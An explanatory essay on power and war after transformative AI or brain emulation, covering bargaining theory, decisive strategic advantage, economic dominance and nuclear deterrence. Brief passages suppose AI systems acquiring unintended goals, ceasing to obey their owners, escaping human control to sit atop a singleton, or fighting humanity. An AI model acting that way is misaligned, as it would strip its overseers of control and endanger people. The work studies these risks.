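# Power and conflict after transformative AI or whole-brain emulation

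## What are transformative AI and whole-brain emulation, and why might they lead to conflict?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. Each such copy is called an emulation. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and the cost and date of a first success are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and scholars of international relations discuss the two technologies together because either could take over most of the work people now do, including that of scientists, soldiers and officials. States and companies draw much of their power from this work, so a change in who or what does it could change who rules and who has reason to fight.

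"Transformative" describes an effect that more than one kind of AI could have. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all of them. A system well short of AGI might transform the economy if it did enough of the right work, and AGI might not transform anything if its owners didn't let it be used. Most arguments about power and war assume at least AGI. These arguments are fairly new to the study of international politics. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that scholars in the field have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, which works only in particular domains.

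### Labour that its owner can copy

A country that wants more engineers has to raise and educate them, which takes decades, or attract them from elsewhere. The owner of a trained AI system or an emulation needs only another computer to run a second copy, and the copy has every skill of the original. Both also think faster on faster hardware. Whoever controls the computers decides what the copies do, at least for as long as they obey. Developers shape an AI system's motives by training it, and may give it goals they did not intend, while an emulation would inherit the memories and loyalties of one person.

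In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the cost of running an AI model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the stock of hardware for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers at a given level grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. If AI systems and human researchers each contributed one unit of research effort at the start of a year, they would contribute 25 and about 1.05 units by the end, a thirteenfold rise in the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They think the 25-fold figure is, if anything, too low, because developers could use the same gains to make AI workers smarter as well as more numerous.

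The calculation assumes that trends measured in early 2025 continue until AI matches human researchers, and beyond. The step from research effort to usable technology is even less certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields that depend on expensive or slow experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who add that even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research, would ease some of these limits more than others, because AI research, unlike drug trials, happens largely on computers.

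Human deliberation would not speed up along with events. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but leaders who kept the final decision would still have to think at human speed.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

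METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November 2026. Relaying a report by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold rise in a year. Models do worse at work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful; the models were also worse than people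 at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest. It also argues that from June to October the length of task that OpenAI's models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

It is harder to settle whether AI already speeds up AI research. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmarks have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic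 using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7, and its employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, though METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. There are reasons to doubt that research has sped up lastingly. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration, and the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. A real speed-up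 at Anthropic over the past year now looks more likely than not, but one year at one company is little evidence from which to predict an intelligence explosion.

### One power at the top, or several

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no one can successfully challenge. The agency could be a conquering state, a company, an AI system or a world government that states set up by treaty. A multipolar outcome is a world in which several independent powers hold advanced AI or emulations. One party could turn a multipolar world into a singleton if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all others and to keep that position. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a passage from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy. They add that if people lost control of a superintelligence, the machine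 might end up at the top.

A singleton would end war between great powers, since no rival could hope to win one, but everyone would then depend on the aims of whoever was in charge. If several powers remained, they could check one another, but they could also fight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also warned that, in a multipolar world, unrestrained competition among emulations could eliminate minds that spend anything on culture, and that only a singleton could prevent this. Neither outcome is clearly safer. The transition to a singleton is also dangerous, because a state that expects to come under someone else's singleton has a strong reason to resist while it still can.

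How large a lead a would-be singleton needs depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. A modest advantage may be enough to subdue everyone else if attacking is easy, but a weaker power can hold out against a much stronger one if defending is easy. AI could shift the balance either way, even within a single field. In cybersecurity, for example, it can help defenders secure their networks and help attackers get into them. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that AI would favour attackers by helping states or smaller groups invent biological weapons, but they also report analysts who expect countermeasures or espionage to erode such advantages. The balance may also differ between cyberspace, biology and conventional war.

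### The bargaining model of war

Conflicting interests alone do not explain war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting, and a theory of war has to explain why they fail to reach it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out this puzzle in the form that most later work uses.

Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, for instance a stretch of territory. Let x be the share that A gets in a settlement, which leaves 1 − x for B. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. On average, then, A can expect p − a from fighting and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers any settlement in which x is greater than p − a. B prefers any settlement in which 1 − x is greater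 than 1 − p − b, which is the same as x being less than p + b. Both prefer peace whenever

p − a < x < p + b.

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

If p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, because fighting destroys the other 0.2. A's military superiority earns it the larger share but gives it no reason to fight, since both sides do better than war under any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. At x = 0.6, for example, A gets 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of an expected 0.3.

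This argument assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, that the prize can be finely divided, and that each state acts as one person. Fearon sets aside leaders who take the gains of war while their citizens bear the costs, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. He also measures the costs a and b relative to what is at stake. If the prize became five times as valuable and the damage stayed the same, each cost in the example would fall from 0.1 to 0.02, and the range would narrow to between 0.58 and 0.62. A technology that promised a century of progress in a decade might raise the stakes in this way. Cheap autonomous forces would also narrow the range, by making fighting less costly. A deal would still be possible in both cases, but smaller errors would be enough to miss it.

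### Why a deal can fail

Fearon allows three explanations for why rational states might fight anyway: private information combined with a motive to mislead, commitment problems, and indivisible goods.

Suppose that A puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B, which knows of a weapon that A has not seen, puts its own at 0.65. A then insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.55, and no division of 1 can satisfy both. In general, the range vanishes when the two estimates of victory add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs. B could try to resolve the disagreement by telling A about the weapon, but A has reason to doubt the claim, because a weak state would also want its rival to think it strong. Or B may keep quiet because disclosure would help A copy or counter the weapon.

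AI makes this problem worse in some respects. Rendall and colleagues observe that a rival cannot count AI systems as it counts planes or missiles, and a secret cyberattack may have crippled one side without its knowledge. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and notes that nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a probability of winning a war. Two states with advanced AI would face the same difficulty. AI companies already have a related motive for secrecy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development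 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A foreign government that relied on the public report would have underestimated the pace of AI development.

Better information does not always bring peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the example of Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. He explains such cases through commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and motive to break it, and no authority above states can enforce the deal. A state that is falling behind may doubt its rising rival's promises and attack before the rival grows stronger, which is called preventive war.

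A strong advantage for whoever strikes first also creates a commitment problem. In a variant of the worked case, A's chance of winning is 0.75 if A attacks by surprise and 0.45 if B does. With costs still at 0.1 each, A expects 0.65 from a surprise attack and B expects 0.45. Those sum to 1.1, so no division would make both sides willing to wait. Some division would still be better for both than any war that actually happened. If A struck first, for example, B would end up with 0.15 on average, and both would have done better with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. But B could do better than 0.3 by striking first, and neither side can bind itself not to attack. The offence-defence balance can therefore be a direct cause of war, because a technology that favours surprise attacks can undo a settlement even when both sides know each other's strength exactly.

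Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden change in power. Deterring a rival means paying for forces year after year, and a state may come to prefer a single war to that continuing expense if it expects victory to remove the threat. A long AI arms race could present a government with the same choice.

Fearon finds indivisible goods the least convincing explanation for war. Only one prince could take the throne of Spain, and the dispute over it set off the Franco-Prussian war. But states can usually pay each other or trade concessions on different issues, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia. If a prize can have only one holder, the parties could draw lots. A lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 gives A the same odds as the war in the worked case and destroys nothing. Powell concludes that the underlying problem is commitment, since the loser of the lottery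 can still fight. The top position in a singleton seems indivisible because only one agency can hold it, but states might share control of that agency if each could trust the others not to seize it.

The model is less useful when one side is overwhelmingly strong. A prefers war to any settlement that gives B more than 1 − p + a. With p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, B can get at most 0.02, so a peaceful bargain exists but amounts to surrender. Goldstein therefore limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power, and compares the extreme case to people stepping on ant-hills.

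## Could one state or company gain a lasting lead over all others?

Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as one that would allow its holder "complete world domination", as quoted in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). The advantage would also have to last, and leads in technology seldom do. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. People who expect AI to be different think that a small lead could grow by itself, that it could produce weapons no rival could counter, or that the leading economy could outgrow the others without a war.

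### A short lead that grows

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a short lead could be enough. He writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). In those months, the leader might go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman systems.

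Suppose that a follower is always six months behind the leader and, unrealistically, that a single number measures capability. If the number doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. In both cases the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months, but the gap is wider in the second because capability grows more in that time. With a doubling every 3.6 months, as in the current trend in task length, the leader is about three times as capable. That lead matters a good deal commercially, but it is far from enough for world domination.

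Reaching superintelligence first would also not be enough to secure a lasting lead. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rejects the idea that the United States would automatically become supreme by getting there a week before China. It argues that the outcome depends on the size of the gap, and that China would probably keep its power if its systems stayed nearly as good as American ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a system able to overwhelm rivals who have today's AI might not overwhelm rivals who are only slightly behind.

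Much then depends on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder. If AI systems find better algorithms, and the resulting systems find still better ones, the gap between the leader and its rivals could become very large. If the improvements get smaller, the leader slows down first, while the follower goes through the same steps six months later and closes most of the gap. An intelligence explosion that slowed in this way would give the leader a period of superiority perhaps no longer than its original lead. To make its advantage last, the leader would have to use that period to do something its rivals could not undo.

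### New weapons

The leader might use the time to build weapons. AI could speed up a whole field of military science, so it would not need to produce a single marvellous invention. In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have advanced by a century at the old pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value depends on being hard to find, and the last of them would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

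Other writers expect a larger advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and others, compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. The analogy is less helpful than it looks, because Cortés also had thousands of indigenous allies and benefited from a smallpox epidemic.

Armed forces may not be ready to use what AI offers them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military assimilates it. He compared an organisation that cannot adopt AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

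The leader would also have to survive the attempt to dominate. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence limits what even a technologically superior state can impose on others. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold. They report that Coates, in a manuscript unpublished as of February 2026, concludes that these conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, even for the only state with powerful AI.

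If a plan has five requirements of this kind, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the plan succeeds only about a third of the time. But the requirements may not be independent, because an AI system that could meet one might well be able to meet the others. The chance for the whole plan would then be closer to 80 per cent. Aschenbrenner expects the military advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", which in effect assumes that superintelligence would meet them all. Coates's conclusion is a useful counterweight, but it deserves less confidence than a published one because critics have not had a chance to attack the argument for it.

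A leader may also misjudge how far ahead it is. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test. Some senior officials in Washington still doubted that their monopoly was over, according to the Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw*. The paper predicts that AI will offer no equivalent of those filters. A state could therefore try to use an advantage it had already lost.

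### Outgrowing everyone else

Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose technologies and long-run shifts in economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons did. Davidson describes how AI might shift the balance without any aggression, if the leading country's economy grew until all others were negligible by comparison. This could not happen if every economy grew exponentially at the same rate. If one economy has 60 per cent of world output and another has 40, and both grow by 3 per cent a year, both double in about 23 years and the split is still 60/40.

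AGI could change this if machines came to do physical work as well. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could spend the output on computers and robots, which would produce more output to reinvest in the same way. Davidson thinks this loop, together with others that already exist, would make growth accelerate as an economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

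A simple equation for growth of this kind is

dY/dt = kY²,

where Y is output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is the increase divided by output, or kY, so it rises in proportion to the size of the economy. If output starts at Y₀, the solution is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t).

If world output starts at 1, the two economies begin at 0.6 and 0.4. When kt = 1, the larger has grown to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the smaller to 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the larger economy's share has risen from 60 to 69 per cent. When kt = 1.5, they have reached 6 and 1, and the share is 86 per cent. If k were 0.05 a year, the larger economy would start out growing at 3 per cent a year and the smaller at 2. The larger economy's share would reach 69 per cent after 20 years and 86 per cent after 30, when it would be growing at 30 per cent a year.

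The equation cannot hold forever, because it makes the larger economy infinite shortly afterwards, at kt = 1.67. Davidson accepts that growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology and that other countries would then catch up, unless the leader had used its temporary lead to seize something they could not copy, such as resources beyond Earth.

The worked case also assumes that each economy grows only from its own output. If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than that of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it did not trade with a bloc made up of all other countries, its share would fall to 10 per cent by kt = 1 under the same equation. A would-be leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose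 eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. One precedent is weak support for assuming an eightfold rise, but the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Many countries help produce advanced chips, and to make them alone the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and it might accept a few bad years, or only weeks if growth were fast enough, in exchange for dominance. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

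But decoupling might not damage both sides equally. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others, who could still trade among themselves, kept two-thirds of theirs, the leader's share of total output would fall from 60% to 43%, putting it behind the others. Whether decoupling helps the leader depends on which side can replace its lost suppliers sooner, and AI that is good at design might not help much if it has few factories to work with.

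A bloc that tries to outgrow the rest may also be politically hard to form and hold together. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who saw this coming might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could keep such a bloc united, and that the risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

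### How quickly others catch up

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that a follower can copy technology that a leader has to discover. This is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. If every new idea reached both economies at once, each growth rate in the equation would depend on their combined output, so the rates would be equal and the split would stay at 60/40 however fast both grew. If ideas leaked at half strength, the difference between the growth rates would be half as large.

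So far, AI models have leaked, or followers have reinvented them, quite fast. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, observe that companies offering open models, which anyone can download, consistently match what the best models could do about six months earlier. One reason is that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, by an estimate they cite, so it falls to an eighth in two years. Another is that capability rises slowly with computing power, so a leader who spends much more than a rival gains only a modest advantage.

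GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a much better model, V3, which it said cost just over $5 million to train. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research costs, and that others can now copy V3 without repeating DeepSeek's research.

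They also doubt that a company can lock in its lead by attracting more users, whose data would improve its models and so attract still more users. Developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, and a rival's engineers can create such problems without many users.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib point out that analyses of that period predate DeepSeek's success and the change in training methods. The two positions are partly compatible, because one firm could dominate the market for the most capable models while many cheap imitators followed six months behind. The imitators would keep prices down in a consumer market, but during an intelligence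 explosion they might be too far behind to catch up.

Comparing countries leads to the same conclusion as comparing companies. In 2024 the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), these advantages did not produce a lasting gap in capability, partly because developers learned to do more with less computing power.

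Countries with equally capable models could still differ in power, however. Once AI does most of the work, a country with ten times the hardware can run about ten times as many copies of the same model. A rival that steals the model still needs the hardware to run it, and Goldstein and Salib explicitly leave the markets for chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power. If it does, the short lag between models will be a poor guide to the balance of power between states.

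A government that wanted to keep its lead could try to stop the leaks, but *Against racing to AGI* says the major AI laboratories are unlikely to have cybersecurity good enough to rule out theft soon. Davidson gives examples of leaks that need no spy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the announcement made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of any system they can pay to use, and take apart any robot they can buy. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects leaks to fall sharply once AI systems replace human researchers, because foreign powers would then have nobody with important secrets to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world, given a head start of years or possibly months, if nobody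 attacked it or cut off its trade. This could be right about research secrets, but it assumes the AI systems are loyal and the leader is already well ahead of foreign hackers.

A leading country's technology could spread through ordinary business. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a lot by helping, for example, German manufacturers build better robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. The US government could forbid the sales, but it would forgo the revenue, and the customers might turn to Chinese companies instead. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks a coalition of the United States and its allies is most likely to attempt this against authoritarian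 states, since export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. A small group that had seized power at home might also attempt it.

### Could a company do it?

A company is easier to coordinate than a country and would be less likely to make sales that helped its rivals. In Davidson's scenario, a company automates AI research first and then protects its lead, for instance by buying most of the world's AI chips or lobbying for favourable rules. It would soon control nearly all high-quality mental labour but would still own very few factories.

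The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. Davidson generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of its own and has nine months before a competitor catches up. To exceed the world's current total in that time, its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson first estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, so nine doublings would take nine years. He now thinks the outcome is more plausible, because the company might already have gone through an intelligence explosion before it started building. A government would probably intervene to protect its own interests well before the company succeeded, and Davidson calls success plausible but unlikely.

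### Eight possible worlds

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at the American research organisation RAND, treats the number of actors who develop AGI as crucial to who gains the advantage. Its eight scenarios combine centralised or decentralised development with one of four outcomes.

| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
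|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (China) |
| The United States and its adversaries both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Centralised development could give the United States or an adversary a large advantage. Decentralised development could lead to shared governance, or to disorder if non-state groups became much more powerful. The table also shows that the number of developers does not by itself determine whether one state becomes dominant or power stays balanced between the United States and its rivals.

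Pavel and colleagues drew on existing literature and 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They assumed that AGI is possible and would be transformative, and they chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. The table has a centralised outcome in four of its eight cases, but this does not indicate how likely such an outcome is. The table also cannot confirm that centralisation decides the outcome, because the scenarios were built around that distinction.

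## Would nuclear weapons still protect a state that fell behind?

However large a lead one country built up, its main rivals would still have nuclear weapons. North Korea shows how well these can protect a weak state. It has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2 per cent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. With nuclear weapons, North Korea can deter an invasion by itself. James Fearon, who set out the bargaining model of war, uses this example in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AGI is unlikely to remove this protection, even from a state without its own AGI.

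### Why conquest does not pay

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To have one, it must keep some of its weapons where an attacker cannot find or destroy them. The United States spreads its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone.

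Fearon, following the economist Thomas Schelling, notes that nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities before anyone has defeated its army. Against these weapons, a strong army can no longer protect the people behind it.

In the lopsided case from the bargaining model, A would win a war with probability 0.99 and suffer losses worth 0.01 of the prize. If B can also destroy A's cities before being defeated, and A values those cities 50 times as much as the prize, then war is worth 0.99 − 50, or about −49, to A. A does better by leaving B alone. A bigger army would hardly help, since it could raise A's chance of winning only from 0.99 to 1.

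A must also believe that B would carry out the threat. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more, so a government fighting for its survival is very hard to coerce. Nuclear powers might still fight over Taiwan or Kashmir, where both sides care a great deal.

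### How AI might remove the second strike

In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani assessed the danger to a nuclear state that fell behind, and they explained their reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast. An attacker could try to destroy its rival's whole arsenal at once, shoot down the missiles launched in reply, or block the order to launch them.

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor and coordinating underwater drones. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain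 reliable for at least 20 years.

Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable, because AI is already good at searching masses of satellite images for a known shape. But a defender whose AI is worse than the attacker's can still hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks and move the real ones under cloud cover.

A missile defence would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them all in under 30 minutes. The missiles can release decoys, which cost far less than the interceptors the defence might waste on them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and he thinks it might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

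Command systems are harder to assess, because the main threat to them is hacking. The American nuclear command network is made up of more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without seeming to start a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has ceased to exist. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had a system called Dead Hand that was designed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

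### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

Fearon means his argument to cover superintelligence too. He objects to debates that assume AI can do anything physics permits, because no defence can work under that assumption. He looks for tasks that no intelligence could do. For example, if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI system cannot work out the choice before the order goes out. A defender can likewise vary a missile's path at random.

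A disarming strike would also have to work the first time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned, and the attacker could never hold a realistic test. Its simulations would rest on assumptions about the enemy that nobody could check. Even if an AI system estimated the odds correctly, its owner would have little way to know. The defender could add to the uncertainty by building more decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites an argument by RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI may help more with hiding than with finding, and might act as a "fog of war machine".

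Fearon thinks hackers would have trouble reaching nuclear weapons that were isolated from outside networks. States already isolate their nuclear systems to a significant degree, and could do so more strictly.

Even a perfect missile shield would not neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, because they can be delivered in other ways. Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences. A state might also hide weapons inside a rival's territory in advance. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively.

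He concedes that all this would fail against an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons, though he doubts that nuclear war would then be among the five worst problems.

Fearon's argument shows that an attacker could not be confident of success, but not that an attack would fail. His conclusion that AGI "will not" repeal the nuclear revolution is therefore too strong, and his earlier judgement that it is unlikely to do so fits the evidence better. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

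### The chance that one submarine survives

Suppose that a state has 12 submarines at sea, like the planned Columbia fleet, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886.

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 12 submarines, and the outcomes are independent, there is still an 11 per cent chance that at least one survives. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To bring the risk of any surviving down to 1 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.92 per cent chance against each submarine. If it believed its chance was 99 per cent but the true figure was 95 per cent, the risk would be 46 per cent.

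The outcomes probably would not be independent, because the attacker might use the same method to find every submarine. If the method either works on all 12 or fails on all 12, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one is also a 99 per cent chance of destroying the whole fleet. The risk of retaliation is then 1 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if the outcomes were independent. But if the method fails, the attacker faces 12 submarines instead of one or two. The average number of survivors is 0.12 whether or not the outcomes are independent.

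Whether this correlation makes an attack more attractive depends on how much worse 12 surviving submarines would be than one. In the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, even one is a catastrophe. If the harm to the attacker would be 50 times the value of the prize, as in the earlier example, the average harm is 5.7 times that value at a risk of about 11 per cent, and 0.5 times at a risk of 1 per cent. Leaders cold enough to gamble on averages would therefore attack at the 1 per cent risk but not at the 11 per cent risk.

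American policy has long favoured a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. If the harm rises in proportion to the number of surviving submarines, the expected harm is the same whether or not the submarines' survival is correlated. An attacker that relied on one method would also face the risk that a single unknown countermeasure could defeat that method everywhere. It would still have to deal with missiles in silos and on trucks, and with bombers.

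### Why deterrence might fail anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to find a rival's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) report in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a commentary for the research organisation LawAI. They accept that he could be right, but point out that nuclear weapons are hard to hack because they use old, simple technology and are not networked.

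*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that disarming strikes have so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, each dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading country's costs of developing and making weapons about tenfold, while its rivals' costs stayed the same. In his example the interceptor then costs $100,000, so stopping a missile is cheaper than building one.

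That example needs a hundredfold cut, however. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Pimpale's cost figures come from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where the direct cost of goods and services is 31 to 51 per cent of spending and research and administration make up the rest. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. Pimpale expects production to get cheaper too, since the price of components includes a lot of engineering and testing. But even a tenfold cut would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Decoys would make still larger cuts necessary, because a missile with nine convincing decoys might use up ten interceptors.

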